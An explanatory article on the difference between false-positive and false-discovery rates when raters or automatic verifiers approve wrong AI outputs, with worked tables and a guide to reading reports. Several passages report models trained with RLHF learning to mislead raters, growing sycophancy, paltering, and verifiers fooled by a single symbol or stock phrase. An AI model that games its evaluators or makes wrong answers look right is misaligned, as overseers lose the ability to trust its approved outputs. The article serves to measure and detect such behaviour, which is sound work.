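# False-positive rate and false-discovery rate when raters approve wrong answers

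## Background: the two error rates and where they come from

In AI training, people called raters often decide whether a model's outputs are correct. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. The false-discovery rate (FDR) is the share of approved outputs that are wrong. Both rates count the same mistakes, and people often confuse them, but they can differ widely. If raters approve 30% of the wrong outputs, it may still be that fewer than 9% of the outputs they approve are wrong.

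The difference matters because developers train models on human approval, which might make the models' wrong answers more persuasive. The natural way to check for this is to measure raters' error rates, but the two rates can lead to different conclusions because the FDR also depends on how often the model is right.

### How human approval trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained a neural network, the reward model, on these choices to give higher scores to clips that a person would probably prefer. The agent then learned by trial and error to do whatever earned a high score. People gave feedback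 on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model supplied the feedback on the rest.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training against verifiers, which judge correctness automatically. Unit tests, for example, run a program on chosen inputs and check what it returns. Verifiers can also approve wrong answers, and both error rates apply to them unchanged.

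Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as it goes through the stages of training. To find out how a stage affected raters' judgment, a researcher can show raters outputs from checkpoints before and after that stage and compare the mistakes they make on each.

Calculating either error rate requires knowing, for each output, whether the rater approved it and whether it was correct. Ordinary preference data mostly lack the rater's verdict, because raters usually choose between answers instead of judging each one by itself. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of those offered, and all of them may be wrong.

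The other verdict is the gold label, the reference judgment of whether the output is correct, which the researcher uses to score the rater. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds. For questions about a long passage, three to five people had determined the right answer without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, 34 on average, which people had also designed without a time limit. The raters had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. So a gold label often rests on human judgment too, though from more people with more time, and any error in it carries over into every rate calculated from it.

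### Why wrong answers might become more convincing

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward: actual correctness, which is what developers want; the judgment of a rater who is short of time; and the score from a reward model that imitates raters. Training directly optimizes only the score. Raters take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering, and a reward model trained on their choices picks up the same weaknesses. A model can therefore raise its score by being right more often or by looking right more often, and the second may well be easier on hard tasks.

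Not every rater error has this effect. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person responds at random, and errors of that sort favor no particular behavior. The trouble comes from a consistent leaning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a leaning grows. Their case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealized account, training reweights the answers that the original model would have given anyway. If the original model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y | x), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

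π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the optimization. For a given prompt, a behavior becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively, across the original model's answers, with the weight e^(β·r). Under weak optimization this comes down to a comparison of averages: sycophancy grows if answers that agree with the false belief score higher, on average, than answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues trace that gap in scores back to raters who favor agreement. Optimization enlarges the leaning but does not create it.

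The theorem holds for any behavior that one can flag in an answer, including persuasive mistakes. The same reweighting applies among the wrong answers to a question. If the reward model scores a well-argued wrong answer above a clumsy one, training moves the wrong answers toward the well-argued kind, and raters who favor the same kind of answer will approve a larger share of them. This can happen while the model also gets more questions right. Here, "rater exploitation" means training that makes a model's wrong outputs more likely to win approval, whether or not anyone intends it.

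Some evidence fits this account. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of responses given the top rating by evaluators rose to more than 80% after RLHF, which it describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the models also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These figures cannot be used to compute either error rate, because they measure satisfaction and misleading language rather than correctness. Wen and colleagues did measure the FPR, which rose after RLHF.

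### The two-by-two table

Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs from one checkpoint. 800 are correct and 200 are wrong, according to the gold labels. The raters approve 640 of the correct outputs and 60 of the wrong ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Each of the following quantities is one number from this table divided by another.

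| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a) | Share of all outputs that are correct | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| Approval rate (A) | Share of all outputs that raters approve | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| True-positive rate (TPR, h) | Share of correct outputs that raters approve | 640/800 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR, f) | Share of wrong outputs that raters approve | 60/200 = 30% |
| False-discovery rate (FDR) | Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 60/700 = 8.6% |
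| Wrong-and-approved share, (1 − a)f | Share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved | 60/1,000 = 6% |

(That accuracy and the TPR are both 80% is an accident of the example.)

The FPR, the FDR and the wrong-and-approved share have the same numerator, the 60 wrong outputs that the raters approved. The FPR divides the 60 by all wrong outputs, the FDR by all approved outputs, and the wrong-and-approved share by all outputs. In probability notation, the FPR is P(approved | wrong) and the FDR is P(wrong | approved), where the bar means "given that".

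Confusing the two rates can produce an impossible number. A reader who takes the 30% FPR to mean that 30% of approved outputs are wrong will expect 210 wrong outputs among the 700 approved, but the whole sample contains only 200. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A reader who takes the 8.6% FDR for an FPR will conclude that the raters catch more than nine in ten wrong outputs, when they catch 140 of 200, or seven in ten.

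The FDR is also 1 minus precision, a more familiar measure in machine learning. Precision here is 640/700, or 91.4%. The FPR is calculated only from wrong outputs, but the FDR divides the 60 mistakes by all 700 approvals, including those of correct outputs. A more accurate model gives raters more correct outputs to approve, which lowers the FDR.

### Where the names come from

Both names come from statistics, where a "positive" is a yes from a test. Here the yes is an approval.

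Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) named the false-discovery rate (FDR) in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. The paper is about testing many hypotheses at once, as when a scientist screens a long list of chemicals for a possible drug. The null hypothesis for each chemical is that it has no effect. Rejecting the null hypothesis means announcing an effect, and Sorić (1989) had called such a rejection a "statistical discovery". If the scientist rejects R null hypotheses and V of those rejections are mistakes, the proportion of false discoveries is V/R. Benjamini and Hochberg defined the FDR as the expected value of this proportion, E(V/R), counting the proportion as zero when there are no rejections. They also gave a procedure that keeps the FDR below a chosen level when the tests are independent.

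They needed an expected value because the scientist never sees V. Even after the experiment, nobody knows which of the null hypotheses were true, so a procedure can at most guarantee an average over many imagined repetitions. In a study of raters, gold labels identify the mistakes. The matching null hypothesis would be "this output is wrong", and approving the output corresponds to rejecting that hypothesis. Because the 60 mistakes are known, the FDR is simply the proportion of approved outputs that are wrong, 60/700. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* defines it the same way for classifiers in general, as false positives divided by the sum of false and true positives.

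After the term FDR reached genetics, it was soon confused with the FPR. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, wrote that the two rates "are often mistakenly equated". An FPR of 5%, they explained, means that on average 5% of the genes with no real effect will come out as significant, whereas an FDR of 5% means that on average 5% of the genes that come out as significant have no real effect. One of their examples is a search for genes that behave differently in two types of tumor. The original researchers had tested 3,226 genes at an FPR of 0.1% and found 51. About three false positives would be expected at that rate, and three out of 51 gives an FDR of roughly 6%, some sixty times the FPR.

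Medicine has the best-known case of the same confusion. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes asking 160 gynecologists how likely it is that a woman who tests positive in breast-cancer screening has cancer. They were told that 1% of women have the disease, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that 9% of women without cancer also test positive. Sixty percent of the doctors answered 80% to 90%, which is close to what one gets by mistaking the 9% for the share of positive results that are false. The correct share can be found by counting. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and nine of them test positive; of the other 990, about 89 test positive. So 89 of the 98 positive results are false, which makes the FDR 91%, although the FPR is only 9%. After a training session that used counts like these, 87% of the gynecologists could do the calculation.

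In the example of the 1,000 outputs, the FPR (30%) is higher than the FDR (8.6%), the reverse of the screening example. Most women in a screening program are healthy, so even a small FPR produces more false positives than there are cancers to find. Even careless raters, by contrast, approve mainly correct outputs, because most of the model's outputs are correct. Neither rate limits the other unless the mix of cases is also known.

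The name of an error rate is also an unreliable guide to its denominator. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the pharmacologist David Colquhoun imagined trials of 1,000 drugs, only 100 of which work. The trials yield 80 true positives and 45 false ones. The 45 are 5% of the 900 useless drugs and 36% of the 125 positive results. Colquhoun called the 36% the false-discovery rate, in line with Benjamini and Hochberg's usage. Colquhoun (2015) later suggested in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that "false-positive rate" might have been the better term, because statisticians associated "false-discovery rate" with corrections for multiple tests, a different problem. But calling the 36% a false-positive rate would have made it look like a share of the 900 useless drugs.

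## How model accuracy changes the false-discovery rate between checkpoints

The FDR depends on the model's accuracy, the raters' FPR and the raters' TPR. Training can change all three at once, and the FDR reflects only their combined effect. If the model becomes more accurate, the FDR can fall even if raters approve a larger share of its wrong outputs.

### The formula and its odds form

Pick an output at random from a checkpoint with accuracy a. The output is wrong with probability 1 − a, and raters approve a wrong output with probability f. Multiplying the two gives the wrong-and-approved share:

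P(wrong and approved) = (1 − a)f

The output is correct with probability a, and raters approve a correct output with probability h, so

P(correct and approved) = ah

Every approved output is either wrong or correct, so the approval rate is the sum of the two:

A = (1 − a)f + ah

The FDR is the wrong part of this sum divided by the whole:

FDR = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + ah]

For the 1,000 outputs in the two-by-two table, a is 0.8, f is 0.3 and h is 0.8. The numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70, so the false-discovery rate is again 8.6%. The formula is Bayes' rule, and it holds exactly for any sample when a, f and h all come from that sample.

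A second version separates the model's accuracy from the raters' verdicts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The share of approved outputs that are correct, 1 − FDR, equals ah/A. Dividing the FDR by this share cancels A and leaves

FDR/(1 − FDR) = [(1 − a)/a] × (f/h)

The left side is the number of approved wrong outputs per approved correct output. The term (1 − a)/a on the right side is the model's odds of error, and f/h is the raters' approval rate for wrong outputs divided by their approval rate for correct ones. In the example, the odds of error are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and f/h is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Their product is 0.094, which matches the 60 wrong and 640 correct outputs that the raters approved. Dividing these odds by one plus themselves gives the false-discovery rate, 0.094/1.094 = 8.6%.

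*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the same relation in terms of the odds that an answer is correct: passing a check multiplies those odds by h/f. In the example, rater approval multiplies them by 2.67, from 4 to 10.67. If raters approved wrong and correct outputs equally often, h/f would be 1, approval would carry no information, and the FDR would equal the model's error rate.

The false-positive rate f depends on whose mistakes the rater is judging, as well as on the rater. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) treat a as describing the model and f and h as describing the raters, but their results show that f also varies with the source of the solutions. They had language models check their own and one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to have higher FPRs when they checked their own solutions or those of related models,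 and slightly lower ones when they checked solutions from unrelated models. This is why f can reveal rater exploitation. It can rise while the raters stay the same if the wrong outputs become more convincing.

### The same raters at four accuracies

Suppose the raters always approve 30% of wrong outputs and 80% of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs at each accuracy.

| Accuracy | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs approved | FPR | FDR |
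|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 150 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 30% | 27.3% |
| 80% | 60 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 15 of 50 | 760 of 950 | 30% | 1.9% |

The FDR falls by a factor of about 31 from the top row to the bottom, although raters catch the same share of wrong outputs in every row. It starts above the FPR and ends below it. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 47%, where the number of approved outputs equals the number of wrong outputs.

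Likewise, the 36% FDR of the drug trials in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* would fall to 6% if half of the drugs worked.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in real data. Their detector used sudden moves in the price of a stock-index future to find the times of economic announcements. They ran it unchanged on three sets of dates and compared its detections with official records. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, none of the detections were false. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had an employment report, 9.0% of detections were false. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, about a tenth of which had an inflation report, 81.7% were false.

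Precision on the business days was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% average for the first two sets. It was close to the 17.7% that the formula gives using the detector's calculated FPR of 36%. The Federal Reserve set had no empty dates, so the detector could not produce a false positive there, however inaccurate it was. Similarly, a model that is nearly always right will have a low FDR with almost any raters, so its low FDR is little evidence that the raters are good.

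### A falling FDR that hides exploitation

Raters' approval rates can change along with the model's accuracy. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 80% but also makes the remaining mistakes more convincing, so the FPR doubles from 30% to 60%. The TPR also rises, from 80% to 90%, perhaps because the model explains its correct answers better.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
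|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 150 | 120 |
| Correct outputs approved | 400 | 720 |
| FPR | 30% | 60% |
| FDR | 27.3% | 14.3% |

Raters used to catch seven in ten of the model's mistakes and now catch four in ten, yet the FDR has almost halved. A researcher who tracked only the FDR would probably conclude that the raters had improved.

The odds form shows why the FDR fell. The odds of error dropped by a factor of four, from 1 to 0.25, while the ratio f/h rose by a factor of only about 1.8, from 0.375 to 0.667. To keep the FDR at 27.3%, f/h would have had to quadruple to 1.5. With a TPR of 90%, that would take an FPR of 135%, which is impossible, so the FDR had to fall however persuasive the wrong outputs became.

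The lower FDR still helps anyone who relies on approved answers, because a smaller share of them are wrong, but it does not rule out exploitation.

Accuracy and the FPR do rise together in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using the original unit tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests for the gold labels. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the stronger GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the FPR was 0.97. However, these were different models, not checkpoints of one model, and the pattern need not involve exploitation, because a strong model's remaining bugs are likely to be subtle ones that a short list of tests misses.

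### A rising FDR without exploitation

A drop in accuracy alone can cause the opposite error. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, either because training damaged the model or because the researcher gave the later checkpoint harder questions. If the raters still approve 30% of wrong outputs and 80% of correct ones, the FDR rises from 8.6% to 27.3%.

The raters catch seven in ten wrong outputs at both checkpoints. They approve 150 wrong outputs instead of 60 only because they see 500 instead of 200. Someone looking for exploitation could easily mistake the resulting threefold increase in the false-discovery rate for an increase in the model's ability to mislead raters.

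A drop in model accuracy can raise the FDR even when raters approve a smaller share of wrong outputs. If the FPR had fallen from 30% to 20% over the same period, raters would have approved 100 wrong outputs and 400 correct ones at the later checkpoint. The FDR would then have been 20%, more than twice the earlier 8.6%.

### Quoting a different rate for each checkpoint

Each comparison in these examples used the same rate for both checkpoints. Using the FDR for one checkpoint and the FPR for the other can show a trend where none exists. For example, if two checkpoints are both 80% accurate and have identical raters, reporting the FDR for the earlier one (8.6%) and the FPR for the later one (30%) makes the error rate appear to more than triple.

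The size of the false trend follows from the formula. Since FDR = (1 − a)f/A, dividing both sides by f gives

FDR/FPR = (1 − a)/A

The FDR equals the FPR times the model's error rate divided by the approval rate. Here the error rate is 0.2 and the approval rate is 0.7, so converting the FPR to the FDR means multiplying by about 0.29, and converting back means multiplying by 3.5.

Mixing the rates can also reverse a real trend. These are the four possible comparisons in the case where training doubled the FPR:

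| Before training | After training | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, 30% | FPR, 60% | Doubles |
| FDR, 27.3% | FDR, 14.3% | Almost halves |
| FPR, 30% | FDR, 14.3% | Falls by slightly more than half |
| FDR, 27.3% | FPR, 60% | More than doubles |

The third row shows a doubling as a halving. The last row comes close to the true change in the FPR only because this FDR happens to be near the FPR at 50% accuracy.

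Even someone careful with numbers can make this mix-up, because authors use "FPR" for both rates. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, renamed the FDR the "false positive risk" and shortened it to FPR. Someone who copies two figures labeled "FPR" into one table could therefore put a false-discovery rate beside a false-positive rate.

### Splitting a change in the FDR into its causes

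Taking logarithms of the odds form turns its multiplications into additions. If Δ stands for the later value minus the earlier one, then

Δ log[FDR/(1 − FDR)] = Δ log[(1 − a)/a] + Δ log f − Δ log h

In words, the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the FDR is the change in the model's log-odds of error, plus the change in log f, minus the change in log h. The equation holds exactly whenever no quantity inside a logarithm is zero. With natural logarithms, the cases above give the following values.

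| Case | From accuracy | From the FPR | From the TPR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 50% to 80%, FPR 30% to 60%, TPR 80% to 90% | −1.386 | +0.693 | −0.118 | −0.811 |
| Accuracy 80% to 50%, same raters | +1.386 | 0 | 0 | +1.386 |
| Accuracy 80% to 50%, FPR 30% to 20%, TPR 80% | +1.386 | −0.405 | 0 | +0.981 |

In the top row, doubling the FPR adds 0.693, and the gain in accuracy subtracts twice as much. The total is −0.811, so the odds fell to e^(−0.811), or 44%, of their earlier value. Calculating the odds directly gives the same result. They fell from 150 wrong outputs for 400 correct ones, or 0.375, to 120 for 720, or 0.167, which is 44% of 0.375.

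If the change in FDR is measured in percentage points, the share due to the raters' verdicts depends on whether we change the verdicts or the accuracy first. In the top row, the FDR fell by 13.0 points, from 27.3% to 14.3%. If we change the accuracy first, the FDR drops to 8.6%, and the new verdicts then raise it to 14.3%, so they seem to add 5.7 points. If we change the verdicts first, the FDR rises from 27.3% to 40%, so they seem to add 12.7 points. In log-odds, the verdicts contribute 0.693 − 0.118 = 0.575 in either order.

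The terms for the FPR and the TPR have opposite signs, so they can cancel. If raters became more lenient and approved 36% of wrong outputs instead of 30%, and 96% of correct ones instead of 80%, f/h would stay at 0.375. At a fixed accuracy, the FDR would not change, even though raters would miss more mistakes.

Iyengar reports measurements in which model accuracy stayed constant because the answers did not change. Eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, so the pooled FDR rose slightly. On GPQA, a set of science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and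 raised that of correct answers by 7%, and both changes lowered the FDR.

When several raters judge each output, f has to be the FPR of their joint decision. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes answers that must pass several checks in a row. In one example, half of the answers are correct, every correct answer passes, and each check alone passes 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks made their mistakes independently, the FDR after five checks would be 0.24%. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same wrong answer, it is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. Multiplying the raters' individual FPRs would therefore badly understate f, because wrong answers that pass the early checks tend to be convincing and often pass the later ones too.

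### Recomputing the FDR at a common accuracy

If a study has to report FDRs, it can at least calculate them all at the same accuracy. Choose a reference accuracy a*, keep each checkpoint's own f and h, and compute

FDR at a* = (1 − a*)f / [(1 − a*)f + a*h]

For the case in which training doubled the FPR, four choices of a* give these results.

| Reference accuracy | FDR before training | FDR after training |
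|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 40% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 3.4% |

The raw FDR fell from 27.3% to 14.3%, but it rises when both checkpoints are compared at the same reference accuracy, a*. This holds for every a*, because the FDR odds increase by the same factor in each row, about 1.8. The rise is 12.7 percentage points at a reference accuracy of 50% but only 1.5 at 95%, so a study should state its reference accuracy and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

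The same correction is available from counts alone. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, developed it for precision, with fraud detection as one application. They show a detector whose precision-based score declined while fraud itself was becoming rarer, so the score alone could not reveal whether the detector had got worse. Their method multiplies the number of false positives by a weight, which in the notation used here is

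w = a(1 − a*) / [a*(1 − a)]

Adjusting the trained checkpoint from 80% accuracy to 50% gives each wrong output a weight of (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 4. The 120 wrong approved outputs then count as 480, so the false-discovery rate is 480/(480 + 720) = 40%, as in the table.

A more laborious method is to discard correct outputs at random until the accuracies match, and average the results over many repetitions. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with random discarding on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, and got nearly identical results. They advise against an arbitrary reference value. The value should suit the task, and it should be close to the actual mix for the corrected figure to behave like the original. For a series of checkpoints, the accuracy of the starting model or of the model that users will get seems a sensible choice.

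Medical testing has a similar rule. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* advises manufacturers that comparing tests by their predictive values is invalid unless the disease was equally common in the groups tested. (The positive predictive value is precision under another name.)

Recomputing at a common accuracy has a weakness because it changes the proportions of correct and wrong outputs but assumes that the outputs of each kind stay the same. Similarly, *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states that a medical test's error rates are independent of how common the disease is only if nothing besides having the disease affects the result. Raters' judgments often depend on the difficulty of the question as well as on whether the answer is correct.

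Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Before training, a model gives 300 wrong answers to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. Raters approve 60 + 120 = 180 of the 500, an FPR of 36%. After training, it gives 50 wrong answers to easy questions and 150 to hard ones, and raters approve 10 + 90 = 100 of the 200. The FPR has risen to 50%, although raters still approve the same share of wrong answers at each difficulty. The FPR can instead fall if raters are more lenient on easy questions, as Iyengar found for a language model that judged software fixes.

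Comparing the checkpoints at equal accuracy would not fix this problem, because f already includes the shift. One remedy is to compare the FPR only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Errors in the gold labels can also make the measured FPR vary with accuracy. Both f and h need to be remeasured at every checkpoint, on that checkpoint's own outputs. Han makes the same point about verifiers, which may easily catch other models' errors but miss those of the model they are checking.

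### The highest FDR that exploitation can produce

Exploitation can raise the FPR to 100% but no further. Setting f = 1 in the formula gives the ceiling on the FDR:

Maximum FDR = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + ah]

In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012), Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues proved the equivalent result for precision, that it has a minimum for any given accuracy and TPR. For example, in a set with 100 positive and 200 negative examples, a classifier that finds 60 of the positives cannot have a precision as low as 20%, because that would take 240 false positives and the set has only 200 negatives. Likewise, raters cannot approve more wrong outputs than the model produces.

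With a TPR of 80%, the ceilings are as follows.

| Accuracy | FDR at an FPR of 30% | Maximum FDR | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 83.3% | 80% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 23.8% | 20% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 5% |

Raters at the ceiling in this table approve every wrong output but only 80% of the correct ones, so an output they approve is more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. If raters approve correct outputs at least as often as wrong ones, f/h is at most 1, and by the odds form the FDR is no higher than the model's error rate. At 95% accuracy, raters who approved every output would have an FDR of 5%.

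The ceiling also explains why the FDR had to fall in the case where training doubled the FPR. After training, accuracy was 80% and the TPR was 90%, so the FDR could be at most 0.2/(0.2 + 0.72), or 21.7%, which is below the 27.3% measured before training. With that TPR, the FDR would have had to fall at any accuracy above about 75%, whatever the FPR.

Automatic verifiers can have an FPR close to 100%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports attacks that submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as the answer. These raised the average FPR to 80.6% for the language model Llama-3-70B, and the worst cases reached 95.1%. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers trained models against a verifier designed to accept wrong answers within a certain range of the right one, and training drove the overall FPR close to 100%. When they halved the range by keeping only the part on one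 side of the right answer, the verifier's FPR was lower at the start of training, but the models ended up worse.

Once the FPR is near 100%, the FDR depends almost entirely on accuracy and the TPR. A model that learns to submit a single symbol instead of an answer is almost never right, so its FDR approaches 100%. If training raises accuracy to 95% and makes the remaining mistakes impossible to spot, the FDR will be about 5%, lower than it was for the careful raters at 80% model accuracy.

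## Working out which rate a report gives

Authors use the name "false-positive rate" for the FPR, for the FDR, and sometimes for the share of correct outputs that a judge rejects. The name alone therefore does not identify the rate, but four checks usually do:

1. Restate the rate as "the share of X that are Y". X is the denominator.
2. Find out which verdict the authors count as positive. It may be an approval or a warning that something is wrong.
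3. Find out which outputs they counted, and whether they pooled them or averaged over questions.
4. Recompute the rate from the counts, or from the other rates they give.

### The denominator

The percentage of wrong outputs that were approved is an FPR. The percentage of approved outputs that were wrong is an FDR, and the percentage of all outputs that were both wrong and approved is the wrong-and-approved share. Many authors instead report 100% minus one of these rates, often under another name.

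| Term | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| True-negative rate (TNR), specificity, soundness | Share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects | 1 − f |
| Recall, sensitivity, completeness | Share of correct outputs that the judge approves | h |
| Precision, conditional accuracy, accuracy after filtering | Share of approved outputs that are correct | 1 − FDR |

Some phrases are ambiguous about the denominator. "The model produces false positives 12% of the time" seems to mean 12% of all its outputs, but authors also use the same wording to mean 12% of approved outputs. The definition in the methods section or the label on a graph's axis is then better evidence than the summary.

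In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the "false positive rate" as the number of solutions that reach the right final answer by flawed reasoning, divided by the number whose final answer a program marked correct. The denominator is the approved outputs, so the rate is an FDR. The program compared each final answer with the reference answer, and human annotators then read the steps. The annotators called a solution a false positive if its answer was right but it contained a miscalculation, a logical error, a misunderstood concept or a leap over essential steps. They were allowed to ignore slips that did not affect the answer.

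This study measures the errors of the verifier, a program that compared final answers, against gold labels supplied by people.

Wang and colleagues also report an "automatic accuracy", the share of all solutions the program accepts, and a "manual accuracy", the share with both a right answer and sound reasoning. If the program accepts every sound solution, the other rates can be calculated from these two figures. For example, if the automatic accuracy is 50% and the manual accuracy is 40%, then 10% of all solutions are flawed but accepted, and the FDR is 10/50 = 20%. Since 60% of all solutions are flawed, the FPR is 10/60, or about 16.7%.

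The denominator also affects what one can conclude from the results. Wang and colleagues found that the rate rose with problem difficulty. An FDR would rise even if the program accepted the same fraction of flawed solutions at every difficulty, because models produce fewer sound solutions to hard problems. The finding means that anyone who trains on the accepted solutions will get a larger share of flawed ones for hard problems, but it does not show that the program is more likely to accept a flawed solution when the problem is hard.

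### When "positive" means "flagged"

So far a positive has meant an approval. Many detectors look for faults instead, so a positive from them is a warning. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) mentions that detectors of AI-written text are prone to "false positives on human text", meaning that they flag human writing as machine-made. The matching mistake for a rater is to reject a correct output, which is the opposite of approving a wrong one.

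The table gives both sets of names for the raters who judged 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct.

| Outputs | Share | Name if positive means approved | Name if positive means flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and approved, out of all wrong | 60/200 = 30% | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| Wrong and approved, out of all approved | 60/700 = 8.6% | False-discovery rate | False-omission rate |
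| Correct and rejected, out of all correct | 160/800 = 20% | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
| Correct and rejected, out of all rejected | 160/300 = 53.3% | False-omission rate | False-discovery rate |

The same raters thus have a false-positive rate of 30% or 20%, and a false-discovery rate of 8.6% or 53.3%, depending on what counts as a positive.

A reader who misses the reversal can mistake evidence of rater exploitation for evidence against it. In the earlier example, training raised the share of wrong outputs that raters approved from 30% to 60%, and the share of correct outputs they approved from 80% to 90%. If a positive is a warning, the false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs rejected, which fell from 20% to 10%. Someone who took this for the share of wrong outputs approved would think that the raters had become half as easy to fool.

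One way to tell the two conventions apart is to imagine a judge who approves everything. This judge's false-positive rate is 100% if a positive is an approval, but zero if a positive is a warning, because the judge never gives a warning. The verbs also help, since authors who write "accept" or "pass" usually count approvals, and those who write "detect", "flag" or "catch" usually count warnings.

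Wang and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They measured how often flawed solutions pass the answer check, and also tested whether language models, including GPT-4o, could find those solutions. In this test, a positive is a solution that the language model flags as flawed, so each of the answer check's false positives that it flags counts as a true positive. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that the annotators also judged to be flawed. Subtracting this precision from 100% gives the share of flagged solutions that were flagged by mistake, not the paper's "false positive rate".

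### Which outputs are in the count

Even with a clear definition, the rate depends on which outputs the authors counted and how they combined them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when a language model keeps writing programs for a task until one passes the unit tests. In an illustrative calculation based on figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval programming problems, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time for easy tasks and 13% for hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones.

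These figures lead to four different "rates of false positives".

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| FPR | 25% |
| Wrong-and-approved share, one program per task | 11.0% |
| FDR, one program per task | 16.5% |
| FDR, resampling until every task has a passing program | 28.4% |

With one program for each of 1,000 tasks, about 559 programs are correct and 441 are wrong. The tests pass all of the correct ones and 110 of the wrong ones, so the FDR is 110/669, or 16.5%. Hard tasks have little influence on this figure because few of their programs pass. If the model keeps trying until it has a passing program for every task, each task contributes one approved program. That program is wrong for 3.6% of the easy tasks and 62.6% of the hard ones, so the FDR is their weighted average, 28.4%. Averaging an FDR over tasks, rather than pooling the programs, also gives every task equal weight.

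The calculation also shows how a "false positive rate" can rise when the tests and the mistakes stay the same. Of the programs that pass, 16.5% are wrong on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third, while the FPR stays at 25%. The FDR rises because the model solves most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts are nearly all at hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues measured a "false positive rate" that increased with the number of attempts, and they give the same explanation.

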